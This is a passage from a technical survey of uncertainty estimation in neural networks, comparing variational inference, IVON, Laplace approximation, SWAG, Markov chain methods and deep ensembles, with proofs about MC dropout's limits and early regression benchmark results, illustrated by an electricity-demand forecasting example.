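In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the data, so the program divides the prior term and the $1/\sigma$ term among the batches. It also adjusts $\rho$ instead of $\sigma$, where $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive.

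Suppose the loss has a curvature (second derivative) of 100 in some weight and $\mu$ is at the minimum. Then $g = 100\sigma\varepsilon$, so $g\varepsilon$ averages $100\sigma$, which balances $1/\sigma$ when $\sigma = 0.1$. A weight that the data constrain tightly gets a small $\sigma$, and one that hardly affects the fit keeps roughly the spread of its prior.

In the thermometer model, the curvature in each weight is 100 when the other weight is held fixed, so mean-field inference gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.71. The forecast then has a standard deviation of 0.14 MW whether or not the thermometers agree. This is slightly too wide when they agree and ten times too narrow when they disagree, because mean-field inference treats the weights as independent and so cannot represent that only their sum is known.

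The user also has to choose a prior. Blundell and colleagues used a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives 0.1 and 1.5 as default standard deviations. Graves fitted the prior to the data during training, but Blundell and colleagues found that this made their results worse. The prior's few parameters adapted quickly to the poor initial values of the weights and then kept the weights close to those values.

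The method stores two numbers per weight, twice as many as an ordinary network. Each forecast requires drawing all the weights $T$ times and running one pass with each draw. Graves used a single pass with the means alone and reported that this worked well in practice, but the shortcut discards the epistemic uncertainty in the forecast.

### Variational inference in large networks

For years, mean-field methods worked poorly in large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, trained language models with up to 773 million weights using an optimiser called IVON. It resembles Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. IVON keeps an estimate $h$ of the curvature in place of the squared gradient, and computes the standard deviation from it:

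$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ is normally the number of data points. In the thermometer model, $h = 1$, $\delta = 1/99$ and $\lambda = 99$, which again gives 0.1. At each step, IVON draws weights from the current distribution, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by $(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$ to get a new curvature estimate without an extra run through the network.

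On the largest language model, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Shen and colleagues describe IVON as needing nearly the same computation as Adam, but their language models took longer to train with it. Training took 18.5 hours instead of 15.0 with 125 million weights (23% longer), and 44.7 instead of 37.5 with 355 million (19% longer). For a small image classifier, the training times were equal. Averaging predictions over several draws of the weights adds computation after training. Shen and colleagues used 64 draws in the image tests, and in the language models averaging helped only with more than eight. They consider the extra computation for sampling difficult to remove.

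Later work has mostly used IVON to adapt existing language models. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies it to a model with 3 billion weights, training only a small set of added weights. According to the paper, a $\lambda$ above the number of data points can stabilise training. Raising $\lambda$ also narrows the distribution. Multiplying it by 100 divides every $\sigma$ by 10, so a forecaster who raises $\lambda$ for stability gets narrower intervals without any new data. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) drew weights from IVON's distribution to make 7-billion-weight models try more varied solutions to mathematics and programming problems, but did not use the draws as error bars.

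IVON can be unstable in small networks despite its success at that scale. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with 83 weights, even with the best of 160 settings.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and adds a Gaussian centred on its weights. Let $L(w)$ be the training loss written as the negative log-likelihood plus the negative log-prior, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$. Near the trained weight $\hat{w}$, the slope is zero and the loss is approximately

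$$L(w) \approx L(\hat{w}) + \frac{1}{2}\Lambda(w - \hat{w})^2$$

where $\Lambda$ is the curvature. The posterior is then approximately a Gaussian with variance $1/\Lambda$.

Suppose a trained weight is 3.0, where the loss is 250.0, and the loss rises to 250.5 at both 2.9 and 3.1. The curvature is

$$\Lambda \approx \frac{250.5 - 2 \times 250.0 + 250.5}{0.1^2} = 100$$

and the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the forecast for some input changes by 40 MW per unit of this weight, its epistemic standard deviation is 4 MW. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 MW brings the total to 5 MW.

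This calculation uses the loss only very close to 3.0. If the loss levels off beyond 3.1, so that a weight of 5 fits almost as well, the Gaussian still gives 5 negligible probability, because 5 is 20 standard deviations from 3.0.

With many weights, $\Lambda$ becomes a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, and the approximate posterior has the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \Lambda^{-1}$. The approximation is exact in the thermometer model because the loss there is quadratic. For a network with a million weights, $\Lambda$ has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

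Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, review ways to shrink the matrix. The smallest version keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. In the thermometer model, it makes the same error as the mean-field approximation, giving each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. Keeping one block per layer preserves correlations within each layer but ignores those between layers. These blocks can still be large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block therefore has a million rows and a million columns.

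Kronecker factors reduce such a block further. Take one weight from input $i$ to output $j$ of the layer and another from input $i'$ to output $j'$. The factored version approximates their entry in $\Lambda$ as

$$A_{ii'} \times G_{jj'}$$

before the prior is added. The matrix $A$ contains the average products of pairs of inputs, and $G$ the average products of the corresponding gradients at the outputs. Together they have 2 million entries instead of $10^{12}$. The approximation assumes that inputs and gradients vary independently. For the thermometers, $A$ records that the two readings always move together, so the factored version keeps the correlation that the diagonal loses.

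The exact curvature can also be negative in some directions, and no variance corresponds to a negative curvature. Programs therefore usually substitute the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives of the network and is never negative. The prior adds a positive constant to the diagonal. (One equation in *Laplace Redux* prints a minus sign there, which anyone implementing it should correct.)

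There are two ways to produce a forecast. One is to draw $T$ sets of weights and run a pass with each, but this can work poorly with a Gauss–Newton matrix. The other approximates the network as linear in its weights around $\hat{w}$, which gives a formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx J^{\top}\Sigma J + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$$

The vector $J$ measures how much the forecast changes with each weight. The formula requires a single pass plus a derivative calculation for every new input, and Daxberger and colleagues give this as the reason it fell out of favour for large networks. They report negligible overhead for their default version, but that version treats only the last layer as uncertain.

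A forecaster can apply the method to a network that someone else has trained. Computing the curvature takes roughly one extra pass through the training data, and software for this, including *laplax* (2025), exists for the two main programming frameworks. The Gaussian also yields an estimate of $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, which the user can maximise to choose the prior's variance without setting aside validation data.

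### SWAG

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, also centres a Gaussian on a trained network, but takes its shape from the path of the optimiser instead of the curvature. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and then:

1. Continue training with a fairly large, constant step size, so that the weights keep wandering around the solution.
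2. At regular intervals, update the running average of each weight and of its square.
3. Store how far the current weights are from the running average, keeping only the last $K$ of these deviations.
4. Take the average as the mean of the Gaussian. Take half of the covariance from the variances of the single weights and half from the $K$ deviations, which retain the correlations.

If a weight takes the values 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 along the path, its mean is 3.0 and its standard deviation is 0.14. The procedure stores $K + 2$ numbers per weight, so a network with one million weights and $K = 20$ requires storing 22 million numbers.

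SWAG assumes that the optimiser wanders further in directions where the posterior is wider. In theory this holds under certain conditions, but Maddox and colleagues show that deep networks violate them. When they checked several image classifiers directly, the posterior was close to Gaussian along the main directions of the optimiser's path, and it was wider in directions where SWAG's variance was larger. However, the path covers only a small part of the weight space, and they expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions.

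The thermometer model is an extreme case. Both weights receive the same gradient from every observation, so training changes their sum but not their difference. SWAG's single-weight variances add a little spread to the difference, but its distribution is still narrower when the thermometers disagree than when they agree, whereas the exact posterior is wider when they disagree.

The width also depends on the step size, since larger steps produce a wider path. Daxberger and colleagues searched over step sizes coarsely and then finely to set up SWAG for one of their image tests.

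Maddox and colleagues used 30 draws of the weights for each SWAG prediction. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages taken over training data. Each new draw changes these averages, so SWAG recomputes them. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, they did this by running 10% of the training data through the network for each draw. A forecaster with a deadline could prepare the draws in advance, but would then have to keep 30 complete networks in memory.

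### Markov chain methods

Markov chain methods visit weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, so they do not have to assume a Gaussian or any other family. The version that Neal used, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), treats the current weights as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height is the loss $L(w)$:

1. Give the ball a random momentum $r$, with one Gaussian number for each weight.
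2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, each of which uses the gradient of the loss over all the training data.
3. Compare the total energy, $H = L(w) + \frac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$, before and after the motion.
4. Accept the new position if the energy has fallen. If it has risen, accept with probability $e^{-(H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}})}$, and otherwise stay at the old position.

An exact simulation would leave the energy unchanged, but finite steps introduce errors, which the acceptance step corrects for. A proposal that raises the energy by 0.1 is accepted about 90% of the time.

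The main obstacle to using HMC is that each step requires a gradient over all the data. At 1,000 steps per draw, 100 draws require 100,000 of these gradients, which is about 1,000 times the arithmetic of ordinary training that goes through the data 100 times. Maddox and colleagues call this intractable for modern networks, though Gillis and Trappenberg point to recent HMC runs on neural networks as a gold-standard reference for judging methods that need less computation.

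Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, needs only a small batch of data at each step. It is ordinary training with a precise amount of added noise:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\hat{g} + \sqrt{\eta}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the gradient of $L$ estimated from the batch, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\varepsilon$ is again standard Gaussian noise. The method has no acceptance step, so the draws follow the posterior exactly only in the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero.

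The correct standard deviation for the single weight with a curvature of 100 is 0.100. A step size of 0.01 gives 0.115, even with exact gradients. A step size of 0.0001 gives 0.100, but successive draws then have a correlation of 0.995 instead of 0.5, so a nearly independent draw takes hundreds of steps. Batch noise adds a further error, which also shrinks with the step size.

Both methods assume that the chain has run long enough to visit every region that affects the forecast. It does not need to visit the millions of equivalent arrangements that come from swapping units, because those give the same forecast. But a chain that stays near one solution misses others that fit the data equally well and give different forecasts.

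Because no formula describes the draws, the program has to store each one as a complete set of weights. For a network with a million weights, 100 draws take up 100 million numbers, and each forecast requires 100 passes through the network, one per draw.

### Deep ensembles

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The method trains $M$ copies of the same network, often five, each from different random starting weights and with the training examples in a different order. In a regression problem, each network returns a forecast and a noise variance, and the ensemble combines them with equal weight, as MC dropout with predicted noise combines its passes.

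If five networks forecast 19,950, 19,980, 20,000, 20,010 and 20,060 MW, each with a noise standard deviation of 50 MW, the mean is 20,000 MW. The variance is 2,500 from the noise plus 1,320 from the spread of the five forecasts, which gives a standard deviation of 62 MW.

Ensembles are usually considered non-Bayesian because the procedure doesn't involve a posterior. Each member is a single best fit, and all members have equal weight in the average, however probable they are. Adding members brings the average closer to the typical outcome of training, which may differ from the Bayesian forecast.

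In the thermometer model with weight decay, the loss has only one minimum, so every member converges to it and the ensemble shows no epistemic uncertainty. Without weight decay, training never changes the difference between the two weights, so this difference varies across members exactly as much as it did at the start. Starting values with a standard deviation of 1 happen to match the prior and give the correct uncertainty of 1.41 MW when the thermometer readings differ. Starting values with a standard deviation of 0.1 give 0.14 MW from the same data.

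Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as an approximate Bayesian variant, fix this fault. Each member has its own random draw from the prior, and the training penalty pulls the member towards that draw instead of towards zero. In the thermometer model, this gives 1.41 MW regardless of the starting values.

In 2020 Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued that ordinary deep ensembles, too, approximate the Bayesian average. Real networks have many minima even with weight decay, and separately trained members usually end up in different ones. Each minimum of the loss is a peak of the posterior, so the predictive integral is roughly a sum over peaks:

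$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \sum_k \pi_k\, p(y \mid x, w_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the posterior probability around peak $k$. Weight settings around the same peak often give similar forecasts, while different peaks can give quite different ones. A handful of members from separate peaks may therefore capture more of the integral than many draws around a single peak, which is all that Laplace and SWAG provide.

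The argument does not determine the shares $\pi_k$. Suppose one peak has 80% of the posterior probability and a forecast of 19,900 MW, and another has 20% and a forecast of 20,100 MW. The Bayesian mean is 19,940 MW, but an ensemble whose members divide evenly between the peaks gives 20,000 MW. Even if training reached each peak with the right probability, an ensemble of five would have no member at the smaller peak about a third of the time.

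An ensemble also does not account for the width of each peak. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member, and Shen and colleagues combine five IVON runs in the same way. The number of forward passes is then the number of members times the draws per member.

### Assumptions and costs compared

In the table, $D$ is the number of weights. Most of the training times come from Daxberger and colleagues, who timed image classifiers against a single ordinary network. Mean-field inference, a stochastic-gradient Markov chain and a five-network ensemble took between two and five times as long to train, and SWAG took almost twice as long. The IVON figure is from Shen and colleagues, and the HMC figure is from the invented example above.

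| Method | Main assumption | Numbers stored | Training cost relative to one network | Passes per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Each unit is wholly present or absent | $D$ | About 1 | $T$ |
| Mean-field (Bayes by Backprop) | Independent Gaussian weights | $2D$ | 2 to 5 | $T$ |
| Mean-field (IVON) | Independent Gaussian weights | $2D$ | 1 to 1.23 | $T$ (64 in the image tests) |
| Laplace, full matrix | One Gaussian peak | About $D^2$ | Out of reach for large networks | 1 plus derivatives, or $T$ |
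| Laplace, Kronecker factors | One Gaussian peak, layers independent | About $3D$ for square layers | 1 plus about one run through the data | 1 plus derivatives, or $T$ |
| SWAG | The optimiser's path has the shape of the posterior | $(K+2)D$ | Almost 2 | $T$ (30 in the original tests) |
| HMC | The chain has visited every region that matters | $TD$ | About 1,000 in the example | $T$ |
| SGLD and related chains | As for HMC, and the steps are small enough | $TD$ | 2 to 5 for a short chain | $T$ |
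| Deep ensemble | A few equally weighted solutions represent the posterior | $MD$ | $M$ | $M$ (often 5) |

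## Proofs and arguments about what the approximations miss

An approximate posterior can give poor forecasts for several reasons, each with a different remedy. The prior may be unsuitable, in which case even exact inference would forecast poorly. The approximating family, the set of distributions the method can choose from, may contain nothing close to the exact posterior. Or the family may contain a good approximation that training fails to find. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) separate the last two problems by asking first whether any parameter setting could produce the right uncertainty, and then whether training finds it.

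### Spread that does not shrink with more data

An exact posterior narrows as data accumulate, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the amount of data approaches infinity. In 2016 Ian Osband argued that the spread of MC dropout does not shrink in this way when the dropout rate is fixed.

The smallest example has one weight. Suppose that the outcome is exactly $y = w_0x$, with no noise, and that the network multiplies $x$ by a weight $m$, which dropout deletes with probability $p$. The average squared error is

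$$x^2\big[(1-p)(w_0-m)^2 + p\,w_0^2\big]$$

Training can only reduce the first term, so it sets $m = w_0$. Each pass then returns $w_0x$ or zero. The average weight over many passes is $(1-p)w_0$, and the standard deviation of the forecast is

$$|w_0x|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

At $p = 0.2$, the mean forecast is 20% too low and the standard deviation is $0.4|w_0x|$, regardless of the number of data points.

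*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a general version of this result. With a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights, training on a thousand copies of a data set gives the same dropout distribution as training on the original, because copying leaves the average loss unchanged.

The fixed penalty is a weak point in this proof. As Foong and colleagues observe, a fixed prior requires the weight decay $\lambda$ to fall as the number of data points $N$ grows. In the one-weight case, however, this correction makes matters worse. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast for $w_0 = x = 1$, with a standard Gaussian prior and a model that allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1:

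| Data points | Exact posterior | Dropout, $p = 0.2$ | Dropout, learned $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | below $10^{-10}$ |

At the fixed rate, the spread grows with the data. Weaker weight decay lets $m$ approach $w_0$, and the spread is proportional to $m$.

The last column shows the usual reply, which is to let the data determine $p$, as concrete dropout does. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 thesis, proves for linear regression that the best rate goes to zero as data accumulate, so that the approximate posterior collapses to a point. In the one-weight case, the chapter's objective gives

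$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{N^2/(2(N+1))}}$$

which is 0.44 for one data point, 0.01 for ten and about $10^{-22}$ for 100. The spread now shrinks, but far too quickly. Osband and colleagues caution that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or on its error relative to exact inference. The collapse should be slower in wide layers, where the entropy term has more weight.

Learning the dropout rate $p$ also relies on the training objective being a good guide to forecast quality. *Deep Insights* tests this in networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. With the noise precision $\tau$ set to 50, dropout rates with a better objective also gave a better test log-likelihood. With $\tau = 10$, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but the test log-likelihood was worse. The two measures agreed again with 50 million data points. With less data, choosing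 $p$ by its score on held-out examples is safer.

The spread also depends on features of the network that are unrelated to the data. Osband and colleagues analyse a network that estimates an average by adding up $d$ equal units. The standard deviation of its estimate is always $\sqrt{p/(d(1-p))}$ times the mean. At $p = 0.2$ this is 50% of the forecast with one unit and 5% with 100 units, so widening the network narrows the interval without any new data. Their network has no bias term. If it had one, training could store the whole average in the bias, which dropout does not change, and the spread would be zero after a single observation.

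Such errors can lead to wrong decisions. Osband and colleagues consider a program that repeatedly chooses between two options by running one random pass for each and picking the option with the higher estimate. If three units estimate the better option and $p = 0.5$, dropout deletes all three in one pass out of eight on average. When that happens, the program picks the worse option at least half the time, so on average it makes at least one wrong choice in 16, however long it has been learning.

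### Artificial peaks and the "is it Bayesian" dispute

With two weights, the dropout posterior consists of four points: $(a, b)$, $(a, 0)$, $(0, b)$ and $(0, 0)$, and training can adjust only $a$ and $b$. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object that this distribution has several peaks even when the exact posterior has only one. In the one-weight example with 100 data points, the exact posterior has a single peak at 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Dropout with $p = 0.2$ puts a fifth of its probability on zero, almost ten standard deviations from that peak.

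The extra peaks don't help when the exact posterior has several peaks. If it has peaks at $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, training can place $(a, b)$ on one of them, say $(1, 2)$. The other three points are then $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$, so none of them is at the second peak.

Le Folgoc and colleagues also show that dropout can give the true model zero probability. They fitted a curve made of ten overlapping bumps with unknown heights, so the dropout posterior had $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ points, none of which matched the true heights. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.8 for a Gaussian with correlations.

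This result matters less for forecasts than it may seem. An ordinary trained network and a deep ensemble fail the same test, since both consist of isolated points in weight space. Adding the noise term gives every outcome some probability density under the dropout forecast. Wide layers also blur the peaks. If 100 equal units each survive with probability 0.8, usually between 72 and 88 remain, and the outputs form something close to a bell curve. A more serious problem is that the peaks' positions follow from one set of fitted weights, so they carry no information about which other settings fit the data.

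Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore interpret MC dropout as a point estimate in a different model. Each weight has an on/off switch, and the prior on the switches favours networks in which many weights are zero. Training finds a single best value for each weight, and prediction draws the switches from their prior. The data never update the switches, so the spread in the one-weight example doesn't narrow. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) gives a related account, in which multiplying weights that have a Gaussian prior by random noise amounts to using a prior that mixes Gaussians of different widths. Dropout's objective is then a lower bound on the objective for finding the most probable weights under that prior.

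*Deep Insights* uses a similar prior to defend the method. Its "spike and slab" prior sets all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero with some probability and otherwise draws them from a Gaussian. The approximately optimal posterior has the same form, and shrinking its Gaussian part to a point gives dropout. But the posterior probability that a unit's weights are zero depends on the data, through the size of those weights, whereas ordinary dropout uses a preset rate. *Deep Insights* argues only that a grid search over rates imitates this dependence "to a certain extent".

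Both accounts use a prior that favours sparse weights, but they differ on how far the data update the switches. If the dropout rate is fixed in advance, the data do not update the switches, so the case for calling the spread posterior uncertainty is weak. If the rate is tuned for each layer, the data determine one number per layer, which is more defensible but still a very coarse summary of the posterior.

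### Improper priors and infinite divergences

Zoubin Ghahramani, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on MC dropout, also co-wrote a critique of the theory behind it. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, find that some variants have an invalid prior and some an undefined divergence:

| Variant | Prior and posterior | Divergence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout (units on or off) with a Gaussian prior | Valid | Infinite | Quasi-KL divergence |
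| Separate Gaussian noise on each weight, log-uniform prior | Invalid | Defined up to a constant | Another prior, or a non-Bayesian interpretation |
| Gaussian noise shared by all outgoing weights of a unit, log-uniform prior | Invalid | Undefined | Another prior and quasi-KL divergence |

The two variants with Gaussian noise come from the variational Gaussian dropout of Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), which multiplies units by random numbers centred on 1 instead of deleting them. Its log-uniform prior has a density proportional to $1/|w|$. The area under $1/w$ from $\epsilon$ to 1 is $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. No constant can therefore make the total probability equal to one, so the prior is improper.

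Some improper priors yield proper posteriors once data arrive, but this one generally does not. The likelihood is normally positive and continuous at $w = 0$, so the posterior also has infinite area there. Hron and colleagues show that this problem affects standard networks, including those with rectifiers and Gaussian noise.

Cutting off the prior near zero and at large values makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. Hron and colleagues use a model with one weight, in which the probability of a "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-xw})$, and a single observation of "yes" at $x = 1$. If $|w|$ must lie between 0.001 and 1,000, their formula gives a posterior mean of about 72. If the limits are 0.000001 and 1,000,000, it gives about 36,000.

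Variational Gaussian dropout can still perform well because its training objective avoids the infinite quantities. The divergence has finite derivatives and penalises weights that are large compared with their noise. Hron and colleagues therefore treat the method as a form of penalised maximum likelihood. An earlier version of the work, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), concludes that the Bayesian interpretation is "technically flawed".

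Standard MC dropout has a valid Gaussian prior, and the critique of the prior does not apply to it. Its problem is the infinite divergence, which Gal and Ghahramani avoided with very narrow Gaussians. Gal's thesis instead proposed restricting the prior to a finite grid of numbers. Hron and colleagues prove that both repairs lead to the same result. If the Gaussians become narrower or the grid finer, and a growing constant is subtracted, what remains is the quasi-KL divergence

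$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]$$

where $q(w)$ is the probability of a point and $p(w)$ is a density. The proof does not need Gal's assumption about wide layers. The derivatives with respect to the weights are those of ordinary dropout training, so the repair changes nothing for someone who has already trained a network.

Because of the subtracted constant, the objective is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, so its value may be a poor guide to the prior's length-scale $l$. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users have had to choose such settings by grid search. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a good approximation to the posterior.

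### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Suppose a demand model has data for days below 10 degrees and above 30 degrees, but none in between. Its epistemic uncertainty should be larger at 20 degrees than at 10 or 30. Foong and colleagues prove that MC dropout in a network with one hidden layer of rectifiers cannot represent this in general, if dropout is not applied to the inputs.

The proof is short. The first layer is the same in every pass, so the variance is that of a plain weighted sum with output weights $v_i$:

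$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}(x)) = p(1-p)\sum_i v_i^2\, f(a_i(x))^2$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $i$, and $f$ is the rectifier. Since $a_i$ is a straight-line function of the input, $f(a_i)^2$ is zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other. That shape is convex, meaning it never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex.

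If the epistemic standard deviation is 40 MW at 10 degrees and 60 MW at 30 degrees, the variance at 20 degrees can be at most the average of 1,600 and 3,600, so the standard deviation there is at most 51 MW, even if the exact posterior gives 200 MW. The argument relies on independent output weights, because correlations between them could add negative terms.

For mean-field Gaussian posteriors, the result is somewhat weaker. The variance in the gap cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends, which gives at most 72 MW in the example. The bound applies only to lines that pass through the origin or that cross, at a right angle, a plane on which one input is zero. On those lines, it covers only the points closer to the origin or the plane than either end is. If temperature is the only input and 20 degrees is set as zero, the bound covers the gap from 10 to 30 degrees.

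Both theorems hold for every setting of the weights, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't remove the limit. A convex variance can be correct, since exact inference in a straight-line model also produces one. To show that these networks differ from that model, Foong and colleagues computed reference posteriors with HMC and with a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. Both gave much larger uncertainty in the gap than near the data, so the missing uncertainty is due to the approximating family.

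Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, accept the proofs but point out that the mean-field bound loosens quickly as input variables are added. To cover a region, the bound sums the variances at every corner of a box enclosing it, and a box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. With 24 past hourly readings as inputs, there would be about 17 million. The dropout theorem does not weaken this way, because convexity holds along every line. Its practical effect may still be smaller with many input variables, since a new data point is then less likely to lie between old ones.

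### The reply from deeper networks

A second hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong and colleagues prove that networks with two hidden layers of rectifiers can approximate any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs, with either mean-field or dropout posteriors. In the mean-field construction, one unit in the second layer supplies the mean forecast. Another outputs the desired standard deviation, for example 40 at 10 degrees and 200 at 20 degrees. The weight on this second unit's output has mean 0 and variance 1, so the unit gives the forecast that standard deviation without changing its mean. The other weights are nearly fixed.

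The result fails if dropout also deletes inputs, however deep the network is. Suppose temperature is the only input and dropout deletes it in 10% of passes. In those passes the network cannot distinguish 10 degrees from 40. If its forecasts for the two temperatures differ by 1,000 MW when it receives the input, the forecast without the input must differ from at least one of them by 500 MW or more. The standard deviation at that temperature is then at least 150 MW, however much data there are at both temperatures. This fits the finding that concrete dropout learns rates near zero for the input layer.

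Depth can also make up for missing correlations. In the thermometer model, independent weights could not represent that only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ is known. An extra layer with nearly fixed weights can compute $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/2$. Independent output weights with standard deviations of 0.10 and 1.41 then give the exact uncertainty both when the thermometers agree and when they disagree. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that three linear layers with independent weights can match any single layer whose correlations have the Kronecker-factored form. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can match the whole predictive distribution, not just its mean and variance.

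These theorems prove that good settings exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that very small weight variances may score badly on the training objective. In the thermometer example, giving each of the four extra weights a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 17 to the divergence from a standard Gaussian prior. Training may therefore lead to larger weight variances and the wrong uncertainty.

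Foong and colleagues tested this by starting deep networks from settings with the right mean and variance, then training them in the usual way. The extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared, which points to a problem with the training objective and not just the optimiser. When they started from ordinary settings, the standard deviation in the gap was often about a tenth of what it should have been, and adding layers did not help. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, likewise found that the dropout spread was nearly flat across a gap in networks with two hidden layers, which the convexity theorem does not cover.

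Farquhar and colleagues reply that Foong's experiments used small networks and at most 16 inputs, whereas mean-field methods are typically used on larger problems. In their example, the predictions of a mean-field network with three hidden layers did become less certain in a gap in the data, though less so than HMC's. The example was a single run, and they adjusted the balance between prior and data to get this result.

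One experiment used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to measure how much worse a Gaussian approximation to the posterior becomes when it ignores correlations between weights. In networks with about 1,000 weights, the difference was large with one hidden layer and shrank rapidly as layers were added. However, every chain started at a mean-field solution, which treats the weights as independent, and the experiment examined only one peak of the posterior. It therefore shows that deep networks have some peaks where the weights are nearly independent, but provides little evidence about the rest of the posterior.

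The existence proofs may require wide networks, but width can cause a problem in training. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) gives a bound on how far a trained mean-field network's average forecast can move from its value under the prior. Its tests include networks with a single layer of 4,096,000 units. A wide network may have settings that fit the data and express the right uncertainty, while the training objective favours settings that stay close to the prior.

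## Controlled experiments on the quality of the uncertainty estimates

The proofs show which errors an approximation can make, but not how large those errors are in trained networks. Researchers have measured the errors by scoring predictive distributions on held-out data, and by comparing these distributions with a posterior from a much slower and more exact method. The experiments from before 2025 are out of date because the networks and rival methods have changed, but later papers still cite them as the main evidence.

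### The first regression benchmarks (2016)

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with 50 hidden units on ten standard regression data sets. For most sets, they split the data at random into training and test points 20 times and averaged the results. The rivals were Graves's variational inference, from 2011, and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), from 2015. PBP is a form of expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to each weight by matching means and variances. Dropout had the best average log-likelihood on all ten sets, including these six:

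| Data set | Data points | Variational inference | PBP | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 308 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Power plant output | 9,568 | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.80 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Song release year | 515,345 | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 |

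The lead over PBP was between 0.015 and 0.12. A lead of 0.1 means the forecasts typically assigned about 11% more probability density to the actual outcomes. On the Boston data, the lead of 0.11 was only about as large as its standard error.

Much of the score also depends little on the spread between passes. Gal and Ghahramani chose the noise precision $\tau$ by its log-likelihood on validation data and used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005. With a dropout rate of zero, the Boston network scored −2.59, level with PBP and well ahead of variational inference, although such a network has no epistemic uncertainty. Dropout added 0.13 to the score, and about 0.03 of that came from a smaller average error.

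Random splits make the test points resemble the training points, so these benchmarks give little information about unfamiliar inputs. The carbon dioxide test used unfamiliar inputs, but Gal and Ghahramani judged it by eye and did not report coverage. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. Far beyond the end of the record, the network with dropout switched off returned a clearly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the mean was also wrong, but the rectifier network's uncertainty band had widened. The hyperbolic tangent network's band was so narrow that Gal and Ghahramani drew it at eight standard deviations instead of two. None of the networks reproduced the seasonal cycle.

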